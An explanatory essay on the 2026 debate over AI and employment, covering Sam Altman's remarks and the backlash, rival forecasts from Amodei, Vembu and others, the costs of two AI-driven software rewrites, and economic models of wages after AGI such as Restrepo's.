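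Matteo Wong, a staff writer at The Atlantic, made the fullest case against the comparison in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). Wong argued that the real worry about AI's energy use is carbon emissions, which gas-fired data centres cause and human evolution did not. But he thought it mattered more that Altman had compared chatbots with people at all. He argued that AI companies either believe their products are comparable to humans, which might lead them to treat people as collateral damage, or say so to impress investors, which he called "deeply misanthropic". To show that the remark wasn't a slip of the tongue, Wong noted that Altman had said almost the same to Forbes India at the summit, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently drawn a similar analogy.

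The objection to Altman's comparison is that it counted the food a child eats before becoming "smart" as energy used for training. That makes sense only if the purpose of childhood is to produce someone who can answer questions. It is a reasonable way to think about a machine, but growing up is part of the life that the economy is supposed to support. The objection holds even though Altman did not say that a baby and a spreadsheet have the same moral worth. Two things can use the same amount of energy without mattering equally, and the day before he had told the summit that people care about each other much more than about machines.

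The energy remark is also connected to jobs. Altman compared what people and machines produce when he spoke of outworking a GPU, and what they consume when he spoke of energy. An employer deciding whether to replace someone needs to know both. TechSpot made a similar connection, calling the energy comparison especially contentious when AI executives were warning of enormous job losses.

### The thank-you to programmers

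On 17 March, six days after telling his Washington audience to expect "a painful adjustment", Altman posted a message thanking people who had written complex software "character-by-character". He said it was already hard to remember how much effort it had taken, and ended, "Thank you for getting us to this point."

The post did not mention jobs, but people raised the subject in their replies. "Nice to know that our reward is our jobs being taken away," one wrote, in a reply quoted by SFist (2026). Another suggested that Altman also thank the artists who had painted "stroke by stroke". A user called Nyx complained that people could check handwritten code line by line, while someone who "wrote" a program with AI may be unable to explain why it works.

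The post's timing added to the anger. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Thanks Programmers for Their Effort, Says Their Time Is Over*, set it beside layoffs at the software company Atlassian, which was cutting 1,600 jobs, and the payments company Block, which was dismissing almost half its staff. Tangermann noted that people already disputed whether AI was the true cause of those cuts. But a programmer who had just been laid off by managers who blamed AI had little reason to read the post generously. A year earlier, according to Newser's *Altman's Thank-You Note to Coders Does Not Go Over Well*, Altman had said he was less interested in replacing programmers than in making them "10x productive", but in the new post he thanked them for work he described in the past tense.

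### The arguments behind the anger

"We always find new and better things to do" can be true of a country even if most of the people who lost their jobs don't. If a 50-year-old translator loses her living and a 22-year-old graduate gets a new kind of job at an AI company, the country has found new work but the translator hasn't. Haksar makes a historical version of this objection in her article, although she doesn't name Altman. She accepts that the Industrial Revolution eventually improved the lives of the poor, but says this was largely because of the welfare state and laws that protected workers. She thinks India is now moving in the other direction, since companies persuaded the government that new technology required the freedom to hire and fire at will.

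If AI makes a country much richer, the country can afford to compensate the translator, so a defender of Altman could argue that claims about whole societies are still worth making. But the government would have to tax the gains and pay her, and Altman's sentence omits that step.

The timescale of Altman's examples was another problem. In the keynote he talked about people living 500 years ago and 500 years from now, while a laid-off worker has rent due at the end of the month. The headhunter's question in February was about that worker. Altman wasn't offering the 500 years as comfort to the unemployed, and he expected the inertia of societies to slow the change. But a slow change mostly helps people who have yet to choose a career, and does little for someone whose employer has already replaced them.

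Many replies also questioned Altman's right to say such things. He speaks of disruption almost as if it were outside anyone's control, yet his company builds and sells the tools that cause it. Tangermann notes that the day before Altman thanked programmers, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted the company to focus on coding and business customers. A warning that people can't outwork a GPU also serves to advertise OpenAI's products to those customers. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton business school, told Fortune in January that the people who make the technology "are telling you what's possible" and are not thinking about what is practical.

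If the change depends on decisions, OpenAI could make different ones. Wong suggested that the industry could wait. The labour economist David Autor, whom Lichtenberg cites, calls the future of work with AI "a design problem", meaning that societies can still choose how they use these tools and who benefits. Altman's best answer is that rivals would carry on if OpenAI stopped. That makes the change hard for one company to prevent, but not inevitable, and it is a reason for governments to set rules for all of them. Altman's interest in the outcome doesn't make his forecast wrong, but people should want evidence for it from someone with less to gain.

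The critics disagree about that forecast. The Hindustan Times columnist and Cappelli think AI executives exaggerate what their products can do in practice. The programmers who replied in March seem to have believed Altman entirely, which is why they were so angry. Evidence that AI is replacing few people would strengthen the columnist's and Cappelli's complaint and greatly weaken the programmers'.

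In New Delhi, Altman also warned that AI would disrupt jobs but offered no plan for the workers affected. Someone who expects his own product to disrupt the jobs of millions arguably owes them more than a prediction. In Washington he said of the shift in power from labour to capital, "If there was an easy consensus answer, we'd have done it by now." The remark is honest, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should release its products before there is an answer.

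He had given a reason in India when he defended iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems while they are still developing so that people can adapt along the way. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he said this meant "accepting society is going to have to wrestle with a new thing". He saw the alternative as OpenAI holding on to all the power and claiming to guarantee a particular outcome. This is a serious argument against letting a company design everybody's future, but a weaker excuse for offering no help with the disruption, since OpenAI could help without controlling anybody. Later in March the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion towards softening the effects of AI on jobs, according to the headline of an Associated Press story in Fortune.

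### Whether he should have said less

Some of Altman's colleagues think the industry has frightened people unnecessarily. In April, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that companies should explain why the technology would be good for people and their families. He spoke shortly after an attack on Altman's home in San Francisco. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’ ...*, reports that a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate and that the authorities found a manifesto about AI causing human extinction. By that account, the attack was not about jobs, so it is poor evidence of how people felt about the New Delhi remarks. Even so, some of the comments Angelo found under news of the attack approved of it.

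Altman wrote afterwards that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that these two positions are hard to combine. Altman and his rivals spent a decade warning that AI might be dangerous, and the columnist thinks they meant it. The column argues that the public now believes them, and that it would be strange to expect people to stay calm.

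The same reasoning supports what Altman said about disruption. If he expects AI to take over much of today's work, telling people gives them a chance to retrain, save or vote accordingly, which is better than promising that nothing will change. On this view, the weak part of his New Delhi remarks was the reassurance, which he offered without any condition, although he had attached one to his claim about disruption.

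Honesty about a danger is also worth less if the speaker resists attempts to control it. In the keynote, Altman called for regulation "urgently". But Platformer lists several times when OpenAI worked against new rules, including when it lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harms. These measures are about safety and liability rather than jobs, but they matter here because Altman says democratic governments should decide how society adapts, and the columnist's main complaint is that OpenAI makes that harder.

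### Whether the wider public agrees

Online replies are a bad measure of public opinion because furious people are more likely to write and journalists are more likely to quote them. An NBC News poll that Angelo reported in April gives some idea of how common dislike of AI is in the United States. It found that 46 per cent of voters had a negative view of AI and 26 per cent a positive one, which leaves 28 per cent who were neutral or unsure.

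However, the poll offers little evidence about Altman or jobs. Angelo gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and the figures are for AI in general. He attributes the backlash to electricity bills and dangers to children as well as to warnings about work, so someone who has no fear of losing a job might still dislike AI.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey is more relevant. It found that most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, though Platformer, which mentions the survey, doesn't give a sample size or exact figure. This expectation contradicts Altman's prediction that new work will replace the old, and it suggests that the pessimism of the people who replied to him was common. But people can expect fewer jobs without being angry at anyone.

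The evidence for India is much weaker. The coverage of Altman's visit cites no survey of Indian opinion on AI and jobs, and Vembu, Haksar and a newspaper columnist can't represent a country of more than a billion people. The technology workers' demands in April show that some people in the industry were worried about layoffs. Altman's figure of 100 million weekly ChatGPT users shows that many Indians find the product useful, but people can use a tool every week and still fear losing their jobs to it.

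## What others predicted about AI and jobs

Altman predicted that AI would advance rapidly but disrupt jobs more slowly, and that there would be plenty of work in the end. Some forecasters think AI will eliminate jobs faster than people can move to new ones, or leave too few jobs to move to. Others expect slow or mild change, because companies and governments take years to reorganise around a new technology. Speakers at the New Delhi summit expressed versions of both views, and two of the best known, Dario Amodei and Sridhar Vembu, changed their emphasis within months.

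### Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs

Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave his best-known forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. He said that within one to five years (May 2026 to May 2030), AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

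At the time, companies used AI mainly to help their employees. Amodei expected them to start handing the work itself to AI in "as little as a couple of years or less". According to Axios, he and others feared that managers would stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI. If so, hiring would fall before layoffs rose, and a low unemployment rate would offer little reassurance in the early years.

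Amodei also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Altman, by contrast, often mentions fast growth and new work together.

Amodei was milder in New Delhi, where he spoke on the same day as Altman. In his speech, transcribed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he said AI would surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within "a small number of years". It would "greatly grow the economic pie", but its speed "may lead to a time of disruption". He gave no figure for lost jobs. In a fireside chat that day, covered in Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026), he wondered whether India's economy might grow by 20 or 25 per cent a year, a rate he admitted "sounds absurd". He also said that worries about displacement were particularly relevant to India. Like Altman,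 he was there to win customers. Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru and announced a partnership with Infosys, a large Indian IT-services company.

Amodei said at the summit that AI's economic effect could grow a great deal even if the technology stopped improving, because adoption "just takes time", according to The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026). He had already allowed for companies' slow adoption in his forecast, which is why it stretched to five years even though he suspected that AI able to do most jobs would arrive much sooner. He and people who expect slow change therefore disagree mostly about how long adoption will take.

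### Why the new jobs might not go to people

Amodei (2026) accepts much of Altman's account of history in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January. He recalled that about 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. Machines took over most farm work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. He agreed that there is no fixed amount of work to share out. But he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and gave reasons why workers might not be able to move to new kinds of work this time.

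One reason is that AI may improve faster than people can retrain, which would leave many out of work for a time. Amodei said this speed would make the transition more painful but would not by itself stop employment from recovering later.

His other reasons could apply permanently. Earlier machines replaced particular abilities, and employers still paid people for others. A tractor could plough a field but could not keep accounts, so a farmer's child could become a clerk. AI can already do some of the work in many office jobs at once. A junior analyst who loses her job at a bank might once have moved into consulting or law, but employers there may be giving similar work to the same AI. Amodei told CNN in May 2025 that AI would get better at "what everyone does, including what I do", as Duffy reported.

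Amodei doubts that people can specialise for long in whatever AI does badly, because he doesn't expect those gaps to last. For example, he noted that image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Many users thought this was a basic limit of the technology, but developers fixed it quickly.

The same reasoning applies to jobs that do not exist yet. If cheap AI creates demand for a new service, a company could train people to provide it or give the task to an AI it already uses. Employers in the Industrial Revolution did not have the second option, because a power loom could not learn the new trades that cheap cloth created.

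There are good objections to this argument. AI learns largely from records of past work, and a new occupation has few, so people may have a head start in it. A head start of ten years would be long enough to build a career, but six months would barely justify the training. Automating physical jobs also requires capable robots, and some customers will want to deal with a person. Even where AI can do a job, an employer may not find it worthwhile if computing costs too much relative to wages. A long list of new occupations would still be poor reassurance on its own, though the argument doesn't prove that people will run out of work.

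### The optimists at the summit

Vembu, the Zoho co-founder who objected to Altman's comparison of people with machines, said on the summit's opening day that technologies like AI typically "create more jobs than they destroy". Kanchwala (2026), in *Jobs Are Going to Be Created. We Just Don't Know Where*, reports his example of ten-minute grocery delivery, an industry that grew out of the smartphone but that nobody predicted when smartphones appeared. The example shows how hard it is to foresee new kinds of work, but few programmers would consider delivery riding a better job than programming.

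Two days later, in an interview covered by Republic World's *Is The Economy For Humans Or AI?* (2026), Vembu said the number of software jobs had risen in the United States and India. "The evidence so far suggests that jobs have not gone away," he said. He expected more work to come from helping "millions of businesses" use AI, just as firms once made money building other companies' websites.

His claim about existing jobs does not contradict Amodei's prediction, which was about a period that had not yet begun. His prediction about consulting work is a good test of whether people get the new jobs. Setting up AI for a business is largely software work, which AI already does well, so AI may do much of it too. People will keep more of this work if customers mainly pay for somebody who understands their business and takes the blame when things go wrong.

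Vembu also said that if humans stay in control of the economy, they will keep earning money by selling to other humans. That doesn't follow, because a company's owner can be fully in control and still buy a machine's work instead of a person's.

Prime Minister Modi also appealed to the past, saying that when the internet began "no one imagined how many jobs it would create", and that the same was true of AI (PMINDIA, 2026). He predicted that more people would find "higher-value, creative, and meaningful roles", and called for retraining to become a mass movement. Like Vembu's example, the comparison shows only that new work is hard to foresee. Modi said in the same speech that the speed and scale of AI were unprecedented, which makes the internet a weaker guide. Unlike Altman, he said the future of work "will depend on our decisions and our course of action".

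Vishal Sikka, the founder of the AI company Vianai, told the summit that one developer had used AI to rebuild a large public service in 14 days, a job that had previously taken 15 people nine months, according to The Core. That reduced the labour from 135 person-months to about half of one. If every project went like this, customers would have to want nearly 300 times as much software to keep the same number of programmers employed.

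One project is weak evidence about the whole industry, and rebuilding a service is easier than designing one because the developer can see what the finished product should do. Sikka also said that AI's false answers and poor grasp of the real world still kept the models from becoming useful business products. He did not forecast employment. Whether his example supports a forecast of fast or slow change depends on how many workers can learn to do what this developer did.

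### Organisations as the brake

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have explained more fully why change may be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their basic view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they did not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

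Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit the pace more than the models' abilities will. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it, and think too few people take both seriously. They say many AI chief executives ignore the obstacles, and cite a prediction from an essay by Amodei as an example. Amodei's remarks about slow adoption suggest that this description doesn't fully fit him.

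In their main example, AI may discover drugs faster, but patients will not get them sooner if clinical trials still take years. Similarly, a bank might have an AI that assesses loans well but still need years to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for a bad decision. Its loan officers would keep their jobs in the meantime.

New companies are the main weakness in this account, because they have no old procedures to rewrite. Amodei has suggested that large employers may lose business to young firms that need far fewer people. In that case, the bank's caution would protect its loan officers only until a competitor took its customers. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the obstacles, for example by making drug testing faster. If such reforms succeed across the economy, AI will affect jobs sooner.

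They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If this gap persists, workers whose results are hard to check should be safer than those whose results a computer can test. The announcement includes a promise of research on labour markets but no forecast of how many jobs will exist in the long run, and a slow change could still end with fewer jobs.

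### How the forecasts moved during 2026

Amodei's public position moved back and forth. At a briefing for the financial industry on 5 May, he described a future in which AI automates 90 per cent of a job and people expand the remaining 10 per cent to fill their time. He was drawing on two ideas, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The Jevons paradox is the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it, because it became cheaper to use. Amdahl's law, from computer science, is the principle that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole.

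The arithmetic is the same as for Altman's programmers. If AI does a share *p* of a job without taking up any of the worker's time, each worker can produce 1/(1 − *p*) times as much. At 90 per cent automation, employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. At 99 per cent, they would have to buy a hundred times as much. The comforting version therefore depends on people keeping the last 10 per cent, although Amodei had argued in January that gaps in AI's abilities tend to close. He added on the same occasion that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption".

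By June, Amodei sounded gloomier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that AI more capable than most people was likely if the trend continued for only another year or two, and announced that Anthropic was publishing a policy framework for job displacement. *Anthropic’s Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which he thought might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". This went further than his 2025 warning of a shock within five years.

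His own head of economics, Peter McCrory, was calmer. In July he wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar ...*, reports that McCrory's main reason is AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all of its tasks done by Claude, Anthropic's AI. But a company can cut jobs long before AI does every task in them. If AI takes over half the work of ten clerks, five may be able to do the rest.

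McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could come true. McCrory accepted that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that companies should slow down. AI can speed up the work of a laboratory's staff without being able to write a good paper alone, so Amodei's account is consistent with the failed research papers.

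Vembu's shift is the most telling because he had been an optimist, though he had already wavered a few weeks before the summit, when he advised people who write code for a living to start "considering alternative livelihoods". In August he wrote that India's IT industry, including Zoho, had largely stopped adding jobs. Zoho had avoided layoffs but was hiring more slowly than before.

According to The Free Press Journal, he blamed the loss of programming jobs more on company budgets than on AI doing programmers' work. Companies were spending money on AI and data centres that they would once have spent on hiring, partly because servers and memory had become so expensive. Their customers were also moving IT budgets to AI. On this account, programmers can lose jobs because of AI even if it can't do their work. The pressure on jobs may ease if hardware prices fall.

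Vembu also gave a longer-lasting reason, that the world market for software was already saturated. Altman had argued the opposite in India in 2023, saying that even three times as much software would not be nearly enough. Vembu did not expect factories to make up for the slower hiring, because automated factories also need few workers. He gave no figures, and he speaks for one company in one industry. But admitting that hiring had slowed did not help Zoho's sales, which makes him more credible than an executive promoting his product.

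ThePrint's *India’s CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* (2026) reported in July that other Indian executives were split. Vijay Shekhar Sharma of the payments company Paytm had told the summit that AI was about "abundance" and not job loss. Kunal Shah of the fintech company CRED thought that a lack of entry-level jobs might force new graduates to become entrepreneurs. Altman has also promised a boom in small businesses, but he presents starting one as a choice. If Shah is right, a rise in new firms could be a sign of a bad job market.

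### What each side predicts

| | What AI will be able to do | How fast jobs will change | Employment in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Perhaps early superintelligence by the end of 2028 | More slowly than some in the industry expect, but hugely in the end | People find new and better things to do |
| Amodei | Outdo most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years | Half of entry-level office jobs could go by May 2030 | A "decent possibility" of lasting job loss |
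| McCrory | Many tasks, but unevenly | No noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by July 2027 | Uncertain, especially if AI automates innovation |
| Modi | Multiply human abilities, at unprecedented speed | No date given | More people in better roles, if countries choose well |
| Vembu, February | Write code impressively well | Real disruption, but no meaningful loss of software jobs so far | More jobs created than destroyed |
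| Vembu, August | Produce software faster than the market needs it | Hiring in Indian IT has already largely stalled | Unclear, with growing pressure for a basic income |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Improve quickly, but lag on open-ended tasks | At the pace of people and organisations | No forecast |

Evidence can settle several of these disagreements. Amodei and McCrory both gave unemployment figures specific enough to be proved wrong. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and if it is still close to that in May 2030, Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 per cent will have been wrong. A rise would not prove him right, because a recession could also cause one, so economists would need to check whether the occupations most exposed to AI had fared worse than the rest.

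Altman and Vembu disagree about the demand for software. Spending and employment in the industry will show how strong that demand is. If output per programmer rises much faster than the amount of software customers buy, Vembu's August view is more accurate. Repeated tests of AI on open-ended work can show whether the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is closing.

Amodei's claim that AI will also take the new jobs is harder to test, but researchers could list the occupations that have appeared since ChatGPT's release in 2022 and measure how long people did most of the work in each before AI took over. Short periods would support his claim, even if the total number of jobs was still rising.

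## Whether people can compete with AI for paid work

In 2026, engineers published detailed accounts, including the bills, of two large programming jobs that AI mostly did. With these accounts, readers can take Altman's remark about outworking a GPU literally and compare what machines and people cost for the same work.

### Two software projects and their bills

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sells an AI assistant for programmers called Copilot. It recently moved the software that runs Copilot's agents from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reported that the new version has over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. The AI bill was around $120,000, and Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, spent roughly three weeks of his time on it. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026)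 quotes Toub's estimate that without agents it "would have taken a whole team of developers a year or two".

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense. Toub divided the work among the agents, but his colleagues built the links to other programming languages and helped review the changes. These arrived in 128 batches, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team also ran its existing tests against the new code throughout, but no human read all 800,000 lines.

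The other project was Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. The original had 535,496 lines, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). As many as 64 copies of Claude worked on the rewrite at once, and Sumner accepted the new version after 11 days. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

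Sumner was busy for those 11 days. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that he mostly read the agents' output and changed their instructions when he found a problem. When agents that shared a folder began undoing one another's work, for example, he banned the commands responsible. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner writes that simply typing "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes" would have been a terrible way to do the rewrite. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The new version introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has since fixed.

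Dividing the Bun bill by three gives $55,000 per year of an engineer's work, or about $27 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. This figure leaves out Sumner's own time, but it is far below what an experienced American engineer costs. Many programmers in India cost less than $55,000 a year, so an Indian team might have won the job on price, though it could not have finished in 11 days. If the team Toub had in mind had five members, GitHub's AI bill comes to $12,000 to $24,000 per year of an engineer's work, which would be less than many Indian programmers cost.

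Both accounts come from people with an interest in the result. GitHub sells Copilot, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that makes Claude. Both jobs also suited AI unusually well. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program shows what a rewrite should do, while somebody designing a new product has to work that out, often by trial and error. Bun's tests made over a million checks, so the agents could find most of their own mistakes. The same article describes a rewrite of Shopify's Shop app that took a core team of six engineers 12 weeks.

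Counting these projects as jobs lost would also be wrong. Sumner says he would never have done the rewrite without AI, because he could not halt Bun's bug fixes and new features for a year. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise wrote that a rewrite this size had not been affordable before agents. Altman was right that cheaper programming leads to new demand for software, but AI met most of that demand. Sumner's rewrite took 11 days, about a hundredth of the three years of labour he thinks people would have needed, so this kind of work would have to grow about a hundredfold to employ as many people as before.

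### Why a worse worker can still be worth hiring

AI is not always the best choice for a task, even if it does the task better than people. The economic principle of comparative advantage is that a less productive worker can still be worth hiring because the more productive one is scarce and better used elsewhere. David Ricardo developed this principle in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries.

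Suppose that in an hour a computer can check ten contracts or teach two lessons, while a person can check one contract or teach one lesson. The computer is faster at both. But each lesson the computer teaches means five fewer contracts checked, while each lesson a person teaches means only one fewer.

Now suppose a firm has ten hours of computer time and ten hours of human time, and its customers want ten lessons. If the people teach, the computer can spend all its time on contracts and check 100. If the computer teaches, the lessons take five of its hours. It checks 50 contracts in the other five and the people check ten, for a total of 60. The firm should hire people to teach, because it then gets more contracts checked and still provides the ten lessons.

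In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a more extreme version, in which AI is as far above people as people are above ants. Some argue that even then AI would trade with people, because its time would always have some other use. But people don't trade with ants, partly because it would be far too much trouble to tell them what to do. Human workers also need supervision and workspace, and they make mistakes. If these costs exceed the value of the computer time a worker saves, nobody will hire that worker at any wage.

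The argument also depends on the computer's time being scarce. If the firm can cheaply rent another five hours, it can have its 100 contracts and ten lessons without the people. In 2026 computing was scarce enough to matter, but according to Vembu that did not protect Indian programmers, because their employers paid for expensive machines partly by hiring fewer people.

### The ceiling that compute puts on wages

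If AI can do a piece of work as well as a person, no customer has a reason to pay the person more than the AI costs. The most a worker can charge for long is therefore the amount of compute needed to do the work multiplied by the price of compute:

*highest wage = compute needed × price of compute*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI needs three GPU-hours (one GPU running for three hours, or three running for one) to replicate an hour of tutoring. If a GPU-hour costs $10, a tutor can charge up to $30 an hour. If the price falls to $1, the limit falls to $3. Better software also lowers this limit. If a new model can give the same lesson with one GPU-hour, the limit is $10 at the old GPU price and $1 at the new one.

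The tutor may earn less than the ceiling because she also competes with other tutors. She may earn more than the ceiling if parents think the AI's lessons are worse, or simply prefer a human tutor. The ceiling is higher if a few companies control the best AI and charge well above what it costs to run.

The Bun project gives a rough estimate of an actual ceiling on pay. In the spring of 2026, the ceiling for translating a well-tested program from one programming language to another was about $27 an hour, at Anthropic's public prices and not counting Sumner's time. Few other kinds of work have such clear figures, and the ceiling may be far higher for work that AI does badly or expensively.

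Comparative advantage does not guarantee that a wage under the ceiling is enough to live on. At $3 an hour, a tutor who works 40 hours a week earns $120 a week. In the United States, $3 an hour is below the federal minimum wage, so an employer could not legally hire her at that rate, even if she agreed to it. Where the rate is legal, she would have a job but still be poor. Altman would answer that AI will also make other things cheaper, so $3 will buy more than it does now. That may be true of software and advice, but it may not be true of housing, because AI can't create more land in the middle of a city.

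### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out where this reasoning leads if AI keeps improving and the supply of compute keeps growing. (He has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025, which he discloses.)

His model rests on two premises. The first is that society develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable human work with a finite amount of compute, though some jobs may need an enormous amount. The second is that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. He also assumes competitive markets, in which companies pay workers and the owners of compute for what each adds to output. In the main model, compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

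Restrepo divides work by whether growth depends on it. For an economy to keep growing, the amount of "bottleneck" work, such as growing food, producing energy, science, delivery and national security, must keep rising, or else that work becomes ever more valuable. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, and the price of that work need not soar. His examples include the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, and he thinks academic economists may belong there too.

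In this model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. Restrepo explains why this is consistent with comparative advantage, which might seem to suggest leaving some of this work entirely to people. If AI designed factories and only people ran power stations, the number of designs would grow with the supply of compute but the number of workers would not, and before long another design would be useless without more electricity. The owners of compute would then do better by using some of it to run power stations. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's original example requires only one of the two trading partners to specialise. When one partner is very large, as AI is here, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

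Once AI can do every bottleneck task, he finds that total output takes a simple form. If all work is bottleneck work, it is

*Y = A × (Q + H)*

where *Y* is output, *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is all human work converted into the compute needed to replicate it, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. People and machines used to make each other more productive. In this formula their contributions are simply added together, so a worker is worth exactly the compute that she saves. Her wage is the compute ceiling from the tutoring example.

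People who do supplementary work that companies haven't automated earn less than the wage above which companies would use AI instead. Restrepo thinks companies leave this work to people because so many workers are already available for it that their wages are too low to justify using compute.

The share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero, even if their pay doesn't fall. An invented example shows why:

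| Supply of compute | Human work, measured in compute | Labour's largest possible share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 900 | 100 | 10 per cent |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1 per cent |

If workers earn the ceiling, their total real pay is the same in every row. The economy is 50 times bigger in the last row than in the first, and almost all the extra income goes to whoever owns the compute.

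Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always go to a place without AI and produce what they used to, he argues, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much as a group. But particular groups of workers can still lose a great deal, especially when AI learns the last task that only they could do and they have nowhere to move. How bad this gets depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, companies automate tasks gradually and wages change smoothly, whereas if it is the quality of the software, a breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay.

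So the model supports part of Altman's optimism. Most people might still have work, with total pay no lower than before. But pay would not rise as the economy grew, and Restrepo doubts that the work would feel as important, writing that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

According to Fortune (2026), the paper argues that most human work won't be automated, because it "isn't important enough to bother replacing". Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. Even then, pay for that work would stay below the compute ceiling.

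His figures also suggest how far away this long run is. He puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at 10^21, or the equivalent of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match about eight billion people, the computers would have to become at least 80,000 times as powerful. By this measure, Altman's prediction that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 looks implausible. But Restrepo's figure for computers relies on a 2023 source, and AI can do many jobs with far fewer operations than a brain uses, so it could do most of the work people do with far less computing power than all their brains combined.

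### Objections to the assumptions

Restrepo's conclusions follow from his premises, so most of the disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

One objection is that AI may never be able to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is about physical work, which has often proved harder for machines than reasoning. Its main result applies to an economy in which thinking and physical work each account for a fixed share of the value of output, and machines cannot do at least one essential physical task. Labour's share of income then settles at the share of physical work, however much compute there is. If that share were 30 per cent, workers would always receive 30 per cent of income, and their wages would grow with the economy. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, machines can also do physical work, given enough energy and computing. The objection holds unless robots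 can do every essential physical task.

Others expect a shortage of people to check what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, and that companies that use AI without enough oversight will produce work that looks valuable but isn't. The software projects partly support this. Toub's colleagues and Sumner spent their time checking and directing, but tests and other copies of Claude did most of the checking. Verification is more likely to employ many people where a computer can't test the result.

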